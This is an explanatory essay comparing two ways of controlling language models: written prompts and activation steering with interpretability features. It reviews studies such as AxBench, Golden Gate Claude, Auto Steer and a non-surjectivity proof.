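# Controlling capable AI models by written instructions or by adjusting their internal features

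## What are the two channels, and how does each act on a model?

A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of writing to predict what text comes next. It drafts letters, answers questions and writes computer code by making that prediction over and over. People have mostly controlled its output by writing down what they want in an instruction, or prompt. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have developed a second method. They find an internal pattern that corresponds to a concept, such as sarcasm or errors in code, and strengthen or weaken it while the model runs.

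Neither method retrains the model, so its weights, the numbers that define how it computes, stay fixed. Fine-tuning, the usual form of retraining, changes them. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a path across a landscape. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, an instruction changes where the path begins, and an internal adjustment deflects the path partway.

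### How an instruction reaches the output

When someone types "Write a short poem about rain," software splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, an attention step carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward step transforms each token's list separately. The model adds the result of each step to the token's list. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation. In GPT-2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, an activation has 1,600 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process, producing the poem one token at a time.

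A written instruction enters the model as tokens, like any other text, and influences the model's output only through the activations it produces. Adjusting an internal feature also works through activations, but a person chooses the change directly instead of leaving the model's layers to compute it from words.

Training a model to predict text does not by itself make it follow instructions. If a user asks for a poem, a model that has only learned to continue web pages may well treat the request as part of a worksheet and write four more exercises. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to the training objective, since predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks. The team, at OpenAI, addressed the problem in three steps. First, contractors wrote examples of good answers,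 and the team fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's large model at the time, on a set of about 13,000 prompts. Second, the contractors ranked alternative outputs, and the team trained another network, called a reward model, to predict their preferences. Third, the team used reinforcement learning to push the language model toward outputs that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the resulting model to a GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 had sample answers in its prompt. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

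After this kind of training, a plain request is usually enough, whereas earlier users had to write an opening that would naturally continue into the text they wanted. Zhengxuan Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, gives this as the reason prompting became the default way to control language models. Wu also calculates that once the text given to the model reaches a few thousand tokens, a 400-token instruction adds well under 1 percent to the computation. The commonly claimed computational savings from adjusting internal features instead are therefore small.

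Models are still sensitive to how instructions are worded. Ostermann and colleagues note that a model's behaviour can shift with the phrasing of a prompt, and even with the order of its examples.

### Finding a direction

An activation of 1,600 numbers is a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and much of interpretability research rests on the claim that concepts correspond to directions in that space (the linear representation hypothesis). A direction, v, is a fixed pattern of numbers, usually scaled to have length 1. Researchers get an activation's reading on v by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If v is the direction for positive sentiment, cheerful text should give a high reading and hostile text a low one. Researchers who only want to detect a concept can train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. The hypothesis doesn't need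 to hold for every concept, and it seems about right to claim only what Ostermann and colleagues do, that approximately linear structure is stable and widespread enough for adjustments to work.

The simplest way of finding v starts from contrasting examples. Run the model on texts that have the property and on texts that lack it, record the activations at one layer, and compute

mean of positives − mean of negatives.

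Dividing the result by its length gives v. In a toy model whose activations have only two numbers, suppose the positive texts give (4, 1) and (6, 3), with mean (5, 2), and the negative texts give (0, 1) and (2, 3), with mean (1, 2). The means differ by (4, 0), which has length 4, so v = (1, 0). The second number varied from text to text, but in the same way in both groups, so it cancelled.

The second number cancels only if the two groups match in everything except the intended property. Suppose the positive texts are also about sport, which adds 3 to their second number. Their mean becomes (5, 5), the difference becomes (4, 3), and v becomes (0.8, 0.6). Turning up this v therefore adds some sport content along with the intended property.

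Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this problem in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. For each of ten concepts, they built one set of examples with the natural mix of topics and another of equal size in which about 90 percent came from a single group of topics. On the skewed set, a direction computed from simple averages was closely aligned with the topic (a cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), and its steering score fell by 46 percent. Their own method, which filters out variation that the target concept shares with other concepts, kept 88 percent of its score, though they measured this themselves on a toy problem. The problem with simple averages follows from the arithmetic, so it can occur with any set of examples that nobody has balanced.

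Contrasting examples find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, proposes directions without such a list. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model that the AI company Anthropic had released that March. An SAE is a small network with two parts. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a value for each of a very large number of units:

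fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are numbers that the SAE learns, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation as a sum of directions dᵢ, each weighted by its unit's value, plus a constant b:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises every active unit, with weight λ, which pushes the SAE toward sparsity, meaning that only a few units are active at once. The hope is that any one stretch of text involves only a few of all possible concepts, so a description with few active entries is more likely to match concepts that people recognise.

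The largest of the three SAEs had about 34 million units, far more than the number of dimensions in the space, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. A space of 1,600 dimensions can hold only 1,600 directions at exact right angles to each other, but it can hold enormously more at nearly right angles. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks use these extra directions to represent more concepts. The fit was incomplete, which affects how much of a model people can name. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the activations, and roughly 65 percent of the units in the largest SAE never activated over a sample of ten million tokens.

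Units have no names after training, so people name them by looking at the texts that activate each unit most, guessing what it responds to, and trying to disprove the guess. One unit responded to the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python code. Templeton and colleagues tried the same typo in two other programming languages, and the unit was active there too. It stayed inactive on "turn rihgt" in English street directions, so it was not a general typo detector. It was also active on a division by zero, which showed that it did not detect only typos in code. They interpreted the unit as responding to a broad class of errors in code. A direction or unit that people have matched to a concept in this way is called a feature.

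### Turning the dial

Activation steering means changing activations during a run in order to change the output, and a control that does this for a single feature or direction is a feature dial. One way to turn it is to add a multiple of the direction:

h' = h + a‖h‖v

In this formula, h is the activation, ‖h‖ is its length, v is the direction, with length 1, and a is the steering strength. Xenos and colleagues scale the push to the length of each token's activation this way, while other researchers add a fixed amount. The choice matters because activations differ in length. A fixed push of 10 units is a quarter of the length of an activation 40 units long, but a fortieth of one 400 units long.

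If ‖h‖ = 40 and a = 0.25, the activation moves 10 units along v, so a reading of 3 on that direction becomes 13. (With a = −0.25, it would drop to −7.) The activation's length grows only slightly, from 40 to about 42, but its angle to v shrinks from roughly 86 degrees to 72. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) treats the changes in angle and length separately, and compares plain addition with variants that restore the original length afterwards. In this example, restoring the length would reduce the reading from 13 to 12.4.

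The same arithmetic explains one source of side effects, which are unintended changes in the output. Let u be the direction of another concept, with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to v. The push of 10 units along v also raises the reading on u by 3. This wouldn't happen if the two directions were at exact right angles, but superposition makes such pairs scarce. Ostermann and colleagues count this interference among the open problems of steering. Xenos and colleagues note that a strong push can also move an activation away from the range that the model normally produces, which makes the text worse.

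Addition shifts a reading by a chosen amount, whereas clamping holds a feature at a chosen value. At every token, Templeton and colleagues split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the remainder the SAE missed, set one feature in the reconstruction to the target value, recombined the two parts, and ran the later layers on the result. If the feature is at f and the target is c, the activation changes by (c − f)d, so clamping amounts to an addition whose size varies from token to token. The feature ends up at c whether or not the text relates to the concept.

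Templeton and colleagues measured c in multiples of the highest value that the feature had reached on the SAE's training data. Interesting effects usually required values outside the natural range, typically up to ten times the maximum in either direction. At around a hundred times the maximum, the model tended to produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. They suspect that in ordinary text a feature rises together with several related ones, so a feature raised alone has to go unnaturally high to have the same effect.

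Inside the workable range, the effects can be specific. With the code-error feature at three times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet produced an error message for code that had no error. At minus five times its maximum, the model gave the output that a faulty program would have produced without the fault. These results support the name "errors in code" better than any number of matching texts, because they show that later layers use the feature and that it doesn't just accompany the concept.

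The evidence is less clear on whether an SAE finds better directions than contrasting examples do. Templeton and colleagues took seven features that had already steered the model successfully and tried to replace each with a direction derived from a handful of contrasting texts. Two of the replacements steered about as well, and five gave no useful control. The test favored the SAE because it used only features that had already worked and gave the other method very few examples. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the other method may do as well or better with more examples, and they see the main value of SAEs as finding concepts that nobody had thought to specify.

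### Two early demonstrations

Much of the current work on feature dials goes back to *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023). Its method, Activation Addition, needs only one pair of prompts. The researchers ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first, multiplied the difference by a coefficient, and added it at a chosen layer while the model processed another prompt. The model then continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. With a direction for weddings added at the best layer, more than 90 percent of GPT-2-XL's continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2 percent without it.

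Turner and colleagues at first claimed state-of-the-art results in reducing toxic language and changing the sentiment of a text, but they withdrew the claim in the later version of *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. On one standard set of prompts, Activation Addition cut toxicity by 20 percent, compared with 29 percent for the best competing method. On a second set, the reductions were 6 and 37 percent, and the steered text was far less fluent. Activation Addition did beat a prompt at turning favourable film reviews into unfavourable ones, with a success rate of about 40 percent against 27, but again the text became less fluent. That test used LLaMA-3.1-8B, apparently the version without instruction training, which would put any prompt at a disadvantage.

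A demonstration in May 2024 made the idea widely known. Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* on 21 May, and within three days it had released to the public a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with one feature turned up, the one for the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. The feature responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, a user who asked how to spend ten dollars would be advised to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and one who asked for a love story would get a tale about a car eager to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. In a post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, the software blogger Willison (2024) asked the model for pet pelican names, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

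The demo stayed online for 24 hours. Anthropic has long since superseded the model, but the demo shaped the popular image of the technique, and Wu was still using the bridge as the running example a year later. Anthropic stressed that nobody had told the model to play a part, whether in a system prompt (a standing instruction ahead of the user's text) or in any other way, and called the change precise and surgical. The first claim holds up. "Precise" fits the choice of concept but is harder to apply to the behaviour, since most answers brought up the bridge whether or not it was relevant. An instruction can ask for the bridge only where it is relevant, but a feature held at one high value on every token is applied regardless of relevance.

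### What people expect of the dial

Supporters of activation steering value being able to set its strength as a number. Turner and colleagues point out that one can raise a steering coefficient by any amount without rewriting anything, whereas an instruction comes in discrete versions, and that steering adds no text for the model to process. Ostermann and colleagues add that people can apply, adjust or remove it instantly. Supporters also hope that this control will not depend on how a request is phrased. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the reasoning that an intervention on the model's learned representations might carry over from one context to another better than methods that treat the model as a black box.

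The same paper, as its title says, studies how that hope fails, and critics expect steering to be much cruder and to change other things as well. Some of their evidence comes from Anthropic, which built Golden Gate Claude. It varied 29 features related to social bias, measured both bias and general ability, and called the results mixed, with steering successful only within a certain range of strengths. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against stereotypes suppressed stereotyped outputs as intended in models that had only undergone pretraining, the initial training on raw text, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. Goyal and Daumé observe that researchers have studied extensively whether steering works, but rarely whether it changes only the intended property.

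Activation Addition requires the user to choose a layer and a strength, and to have access to the model's activations, which a company that sells its model through an ordinary programming interface does not normally provide. Turner and colleagues concede that a prompt is more flexible and uses even fewer resources. Wu reports that methods acting on the internals performed worse than simple prompts on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods.

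## Which channel controls better when they are tested side by side?

*Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, a November 2024 blog post by the interpretability company Goodfire, made the commercial case for adjusting features. Goodfire offered developers an interface for adjusting SAE features in a language model. It argued that developers spend hours rewording a prompt, soon stop making progress, and break something that used to work with each change. In its view, a prompt is an indirect attempt to activate features that a developer could set directly. Goodfire also called prompting discrete, because a developer either tells the model to be concise or doesn't, whereas a conciseness feature has a range of settings. A company with ten kinds of customer could adjust a few features for each of them instead of maintaining ten prompts. Goodfire wrote that steering "enhances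 rather than replaces prompting", and that steering cannot give a model knowledge it lacks.

The post offered little evidence for any of this. It had a chart of average answer length at different conciseness settings, and a screenshot of a steered model discussing consciousness. The chart supports the idea of control by degrees, but the post didn't compare steering with prompting, which can also set a length (by asking for forty words, for example), or check whether the shorter answers were still right. In February 2026 Goodfire added a note that it had deprecated the demo and the programming interface. The note gives no reason, so it isn't much evidence about the technique.

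### An early test of reliability

Four weeks before Goodfire's post, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) had measured the effects of the same technique on Claude 3 Sonnet. The team varied the strength of each of 29 features from −20 to 20 and gave the model two standard exams, MMLU, with multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and PubMedQA, on biomedical research. Accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range, in some cases until the model was unusable. The team was surprised that the same range worked for all 29 features.

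Within the range, the effects were harder to predict. Moving a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender-bias score by 10 percent and its age-bias score by 13 percent, although the feature does not particularly respond to texts about age. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percent, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9 percent. A feature for considering multiple perspectives gave one of the better results. At strength 5, it lowered the age-bias score by 17 percent and the overall bias score by about 3 percent, without reducing accuracy on the bias test.

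Anthropic attributed the surprises to the fact that features are named after the texts that activate them, while turning a feature up does not necessarily produce more of what those texts contain. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) reported making observations similar to Anthropic's at the same time.

The study also included a small comparison with prompting, on the questions about abortion and immigration. Prompts had side effects about as large as those of features. This result is preliminary, as Anthropic said, but it suggests that the side effects measured in the rest of the study may not be specific to features. A model trained on human writing learns which political opinions tend to go together, so pushing it toward one opinion may shift others too, whether the push comes from a prompt or a feature.

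### AxBench

A proper comparison needs many concepts, and the same requests and scoring for every method. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) met these requirements with two open, instruction-trained models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have roughly 2 and 9 billion weights. The team chose two layers in each model and drew 500 concepts for each layer from a public list of labels for SAE features. For every concept, a larger language model wrote 72 answers that included it, and the team added 72 ordinary answers from the Gemma model. Methods that learn from examples used these 144 answers, while the SAEs were already trained and labelled.

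In the steering test, the model received ten everyday requests per concept and had to answer each one while working the concept in. Another language model then acted as judge. It gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for responding to the request, and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 has a harmonic mean of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, slightly below its ordinary average of 1.67. An answer with 2, 2 and 0 has an ordinary average of 1.33 but an overall score of 0, because the harmonic mean falls to zero as any one score does. The harmonic mean is a sensible choice here because a steering method that doesn't control the model can still easily get a high concept score by making it repeat one word, or a high fluency score by having no effect. Zero scores also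 make a method's average harder to interpret. An average of 0.9 could come from a method that scores 1.5 on 60 percent of requests and 0 on the rest.

For the prompting condition, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and the team placed it before the request. Each prompt got one attempt. For each steering method, the team used half of the requests to pick the best of 14 strengths for each concept, then scored the method on the other half.

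The comparison also included several kinds of training. Full finetuning adjusts all of a model's weights, and the team had the resources to run it only on the smaller model and for 20 concepts. LoRA trains a small set of additional weights. LoReFT trains an edit to the activations and leaves the original weights unchanged, although Wu and colleagues group it with the finetuning methods. They also introduced a steering method, ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction. A high reading on that direction is meant to indicate that the concept is present, and adding it to the activations is meant to make the example answers more likely.

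| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Average over all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| Full finetuning | 0.68 | not run | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

(The scores for each model are averages over its two layers.)

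Prompting came first in this table by a wide margin, and the two methods from the previous section, a direction from contrasting examples and an SAE feature, came last. But the margin depends on the model. On Gemma-2-2B, prompting and LoReFT were level, and ReFT-r1 at the earlier layer scored 0.633 against 0.698 for prompting. All of prompting's lead over LoReFT came from the larger model, which was much better at using an instruction but hardly any easier to steer.

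AxBench also measured how well each method detects a concept in a text, and some methods that steered badly detected concepts very well. The score was the probability that a method rates a text with the concept higher than a text without it. Difference of means scored 0.942, slightly ahead of asking a language model, at 0.929, while SAE features did poorly here too, at 0.695. A linear probe scored 0.940, but its direction scored only 0.098 when used for steering. The best directions built from labelled examples were about as good as a language model at detecting a concept, but well behind a prompt at producing one.

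The SAE score deserves less confidence than the others. Wu and colleagues point out that the labels were generated automatically, a process that tends to produce shallow labels tied to particular words. If a label is wrong, a prompt will still produce what the label describes, but the feature will produce what it actually represents and score zero. But bad labels cannot explain the low score for difference of means, because that method built its directions from examples of the labelled concept.

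### Better features

Jørgensen and Hansen describe their May 2026 paper, *Steering LLMs?*, as a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They addressed the problem of labels by matching features to tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball", instead of having a language model guess what each feature means. For each feature, they measured how much of every post activated it and found the tag it predicted best. In a good match, the feature was active on most posts with the tag and on few posts without it. They also dropped rare tags, screened the features for signs that they affect the output, and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

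On Gemma-2-9B, SAE features chosen this way scored far above the 0.17 in the table and close to AxBench's score for LoRA, but still below prompting. Prompting's score had also improved, perhaps because "baseball" is a clearer concept to ask for than many automatic labels. On the concept score alone, most of the gap between prompting and SAE features closed, so the remaining difference was largely in how well the steered model answered the request and how fluently it wrote.

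These results don't fully support the paper's subtitle, which says that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. The features were the best matches from a very large dictionary, so the results show how well steering works with a well-chosen feature, not how well it would work for any behavior a person might want. The LoRA figure comes from AxBench's original concepts, and since prompting did better on the new, simpler labels, LoRA might have as well. AxBench describes choosing a strength separately for every concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen say it used one strength for all features and that they improved on this by choosing one for each. Their choice of strengths therefore can't explain the difference. The better labels and the selection of features are more likely explanations.

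They also doubt the AI judge, which in several cases gave a concept score of 0 to an answer that plainly contained the concept. In a small trial, Danish undergraduates were somewhat more generous than the judge on some scores, but there was no clear evidence of a bias toward either channel. They call the technique they are defending "an exercise in controlled damage" and consider it less useful in products than in research.

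An attempt to rebuild Golden Gate Claude on an open model had a similar result. It used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a feature for the Eiffel Tower. At low strengths nothing happened, and at high ones the model wrote "E E E E E". The useful range between them was narrow, around a push half as long as a typical activation at that layer, and the best setting varied by request. Clamping worked better than adding, the opposite of what AxBench had found for Gemma. Adjusting eight Eiffel Tower features together barely improved on adjusting one. On AxBench's scale of 0 to 2, the carefully tuned single feature scored 0.44, while a plain instruction to always mention the Eiffel Tower scored 1.67.

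Golden Gate Claude used a hand-picked feature in a much larger model, and Anthropic never scored its answers the way AxBench does. The demonstration could be entertaining and still score low on the benchmark, because a user who wants to see a model obsessed with a bridge forgives answers that ignore the question, while the AxBench judge gives them zero.

### Does instruction training give prompting an unfair advantage?

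Jørgensen and Hansen also object that prompting is a somewhat unfair standard of comparison, because the models in these tests had been trained to follow instructions. The objection has some merit, since prompting benefits from training on a large body of human examples and rankings, while a direction on AxBench gets 144 examples and an SAE feature gets none.

For someone choosing a tool, the objection doesn't matter, because instruction training is already part of the model. It matters only for the theoretical question of how good internal control could become with the same investment. Even there, steering also benefited from instruction training. Without it, the steered models could hardly have answered the requests, and two of AxBench's three scores depend on sensible answers. Steering was also allowed 14 strengths per concept, while each prompt got a single attempt.

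Instruction training is not enough to make prompting win on every task. Xenos and colleagues compared their own steering method with a short instruction on three instruction-trained models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On AxBench, the instruction scored higher than steering, with 0.97 against 0.78 on Llama and 1.03 against 0.84 on Gemma. Steering was ahead in the other three areas. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, they multiplied the percentage of truthful answers by the percentage of informative ones. Steering scored 80.3 on Llama and the instruction 58.7. On Gemma, the instruction lowered the score from 79.5 to 71.9, while steering raised it to 92.2. For expressing a personality trait, steering scored 82.4 on Gemma and the instruction 70.4, although the two were nearly level on Qwen. For emotions,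 steering scored 89.4 on Gemma and the instruction 76.7.

The study's design slightly favours steering. Xenos and colleagues tuned their method separately for each concept and reported its best strength among those that kept the text fluent and relevant, whereas the instruction was one fixed sentence with the concept filled in. A skilled prompt writer would probably have done better. However, Xenos and colleagues checked their AI judge against people, which AxBench did not do. Their 23 raters scored 296 answers and produced the same ranking as the judge. Scores can also depend a lot on the details of the set-up. Plain difference of means scored 0.48 on Gemma-2-9B in this study and 0.24 in AxBench.

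The kind of request seems to matter more than the training. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked for the same quality at three levels of detail, for example from sounding enthusiastic, to using celebratory emphasis, to including the word "hooray". They tested language features, sentiment and personality, with eight concepts at every level, on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. An AI judge scored answers from 0 to 4, again using the harmonic mean of the concept, instruction and fluency scores.

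| Method on Gemma-2-9B | Broad quality | Exact wording | Average over all levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without examples | 2.96 | 3.12 | 3.10 |
| Trained steering direction (RePS) | 2.94 | 1.72 | 2.56 |
| Difference of means | 2.76 | 0.07 | 1.98 |
| No control | 1.19 | 0.07 | 0.81 |

Prompting and steering controlled broad qualities about equally well, and difference-of-means steering scored higher than prompting on language features, 2.98 to 2.72. On exact wording, this method had no more effect than leaving the model alone. Training the steering direction helped considerably, but prompting still worked better. Results were similar for the other two models.

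This partly explains why the studies disagree. Truthfulness and an angry tone are broad qualities that can run through a whole answer, so adding the same direction at every token suits them. AxBench's concepts came from SAE labels, which are often narrow and tied to particular words. Unequal training probably accounts for part of prompting's lead, but the failure on "hooray" looks like a limit of the simpler steering methods themselves. However, *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that steering trained to imitate the effect of prompts scored higher than prompting in two of four AxBench settings.

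### Auto Steer and a prompt, together and apart

AxBench tests the two channels against each other, whereas Goodfire had recommended using both. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, February 2026) tested that recommendation on Auto Steer, one of Goodfire's tools. The user types a description such as "be funny" and doesn't have to search through a dictionary of features. Auto Steer generates examples that fit the description and examples that don't, finds SAE features that distinguish them, works out a target value for each feature, and returns a short list of features and values to apply.

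The test used 14 descriptions of behaviour, including funny, concise, misleading and ambiguous, and 171 MMLU questions, three from each of the exam's 57 subjects. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B each answered every question under four conditions: with no request about style, with the request in the prompt, with Auto Steer, and with both. The models reasoned step by step before choosing an answer, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged that reasoning on how well it showed the described behaviour and how coherent it was.

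| | No style request | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B: behaviour (out of 5) | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| 8B: coherence (out of 5) | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| 8B: correct answers | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| 70B: behaviour (out of 5) | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| 70B: coherence (out of 5) | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| 70B: correct answers | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

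Auto Steer changed the behaviour more than the prompt did, and the models paid for it with 20 percentage points of accuracy on the smaller model and 13.5 on the larger, compared with the prompt. Humour was among the worst cases. With Auto Steer set to "funny", the 8B model answered 32 percent of the questions correctly, with a coherence of 1.4. (An answer without the required marker counted as wrong, so some of the loss may be a failure to finish properly and not a failure to know.)

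Adding a prompt to Auto Steer produced the strongest behaviour on the 8B model, but coherence stayed low, with a median near 2 out of 5. Sprejer and colleagues write in their introduction that the median was about 2 on both models, but their table contradicts this for the 70B model. It lists a mean of 4.41, and the mean could be at most 3.5 if half of the scores were 2 or below and none were above 5.

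The paper concludes that simple prompting offers the best overall balance. Prompting did the least harm, but on the 70B model it raised the behaviour score by only 0.02 on average, which is hardly control. Part of the reason is that academic questions already call for a professional, analytical style, leaving little room for improvement on several of the 14 descriptions. That doesn't apply to humour or emotion, which were almost absent without steering. Steering did change the style but damaged the exam answers, so the result is better described as a trade-off between changing the style and keeping the answers intact.

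### Why another study favours the combination

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, judged hybrid control, which combines instructions with steering, much more favourably. They had 13 open models, with 0.6 to 70 billion weights, summarise chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers, and tried to control each summary's topic, sentiment, readability or toxicity. They steered with a difference-of-means direction built from 100 contrasting pairs of texts, at 11 strengths from −5 to 5. They assessed both the control and the quality of the summaries with automatic measures, not human raters.

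Steering alone worked for topic, sentiment and readability. On Llama 1B, news summaries written with a neutral prompt had an average sentiment score of −0.08, where positive scores mean cheerful text. A prompt asking for optimism raised the average to 0.27. Steering raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. Safety training kept the models from producing toxic text until the steering strength reached about 2, by which point text quality was deteriorating badly.

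Steering damaged the summaries in two stages. As its strength grew, they began to include invented facts that suited the direction, such as happy events the article never mentioned. At higher strengths, they became repetitions of a few related words. The first stage is more worrying for users, because a fluent summary with an invented event looks like a good one. Prompting had almost no effect on quality.

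Combining prompting with steering gave the strongest control and, at moderate strengths, the best balance between control and quality. On Gemma 12B, a prompt plus steering at a strength of 0.5 shifted sentiment about as far as steering alone did at 1.5. Because the prompt produced part of the shift, the steering strength could stay low, where it does little harm to quality.

The two studies probably disagree mainly because they tested different steering strengths. Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer only at its default strength, both with and without the prompt. Their combination therefore began with all of the damage from steering and could only recover some of it. Braun and colleagues tested a range of strengths and found the advantage of combining the two methods at moderate ones. Above a strength of 2, their summaries also got worse, and in some tests the combination reduced quality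 more than steering alone at the same strength. The published numbers don't show whether Auto Steer plus a prompt would do well at half its default strength. Sprejer and colleagues list the effect of lower strengths as an open question and suggest that the default may explain why their results were so severe.

The tasks differ too. A summary can be made more cheerful and still be acceptable, but an algebra problem has one right answer, and the reasoning can go wrong at many steps. Some of the 14 styles also conflicted with the exam. There is no natural way to be funny about an abstract algebra problem, so steering a model strongly toward humor interferes with solving it. One study also adjusted several SAE features at once, while the other used a single averaged direction. Because all these differences occur together, the two studies can't show how much each one contributes to the results.

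*Steer Like the LLM* found a result between these two. Adding steering to a prompt consistently improved how accurately models followed instructions, though some models became somewhat less coherent. The evidence overall supports Goodfire's modest claim that steering can add to a prompt, provided somebody lowers the steering strength and checks the output. It gives much less support to the word "reliable" in the title of Goodfire's post.

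The choice of steering strength and method also matters in longer conversations. Xenos and colleagues ran their steering method over 20 turns and counted how often an answer both expressed the intended concept and stayed fluent. The rate stayed at about 80 percent and eventually matched that of a system prompt, while other steering methods drifted. A steering method and strength that work on single answers may therefore still fail in ordinary use, because the model reads its earlier damaged answers when it writes the next one.

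### Small models, for the most part

Most of these tests used small open models, because steering requires access to activations and prepared SAEs exist for only some models. The largest models in AxBench and in the comparisons by Xenos and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues had 9 billion weights, and the largest in any of the open-model studies had 70 billion. Only Anthropic's bias study used a commercial model, and its comparison with prompting was a side experiment. None of the comparisons includes any of the most capable models of late 2026.

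Larger models tend to respond better to prompts and to tolerate steering with less damage. On AxBench, prompting improved by half from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. Braun and colleagues found that steering controlled summaries better than prompting on small models and about equally well on larger ones, because prompting gained more from scale. Larger models' summaries also stayed coherent at steering strengths that ruined those of smaller models, and Auto Steer reduced accuracy less on the 70B model than on the 8B one. If both trends continue, steering a leading model would do less damage than these results suggest, but prompting would also work much better.

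## Can either channel do what the other does?

An instruction affects a model's activations only through tokens, which come from a limited vocabulary. Steering can add any list of numbers to an activation, so it should be able to put a model into states that no instruction produces. A team at Johns Hopkins University proved a version of this in 2026, although its consequences for what a model writes are less clear.

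### Activations that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, ask whether a prompt can produce the activations that steering creates. A function is surjective if it reaches every point of its target, and the function here maps each prompt to the activation the model computes for it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit on length, the number of possible prompts is enormous but finite, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space.

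Even with gaps between the natural activations, a push could happen to move an activation from one to another, and the proof has to rule this out. For example, if the natural activations were the whole numbers on a line, a push of 0.37 would always land in a gap, but a push of exactly 1 would land on another natural activation.

Mishra and colleagues treat the model's weights, Θ, as a random draw. They take one prompt to steer and a second prompt that might reproduce the result, and define

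g(Θ) = ‖r′ − (r + v)‖²

Here r is the first prompt's activation before the push, v is the push, and r′ is the second prompt's natural activation. The second prompt reproduces the steered activation only if g(Θ) = 0. When the feed-forward steps use a smooth function such as GELU, g is real-analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area.

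One setting of the weights at which g is not zero is therefore enough, and Mishra and colleagues construct such settings by hand. In the simplest, every layer passes its input on unchanged and the activation records only the token's position, so the two activations differ. Randomly drawn weights thus have probability zero of making the two coincide. The same holds across any finite number of prompts, because the zero probabilities add up to zero. Mishra and colleagues extend the conclusion to trained models using an earlier proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that ordinary training doesn't make the activations of different prompts collide.

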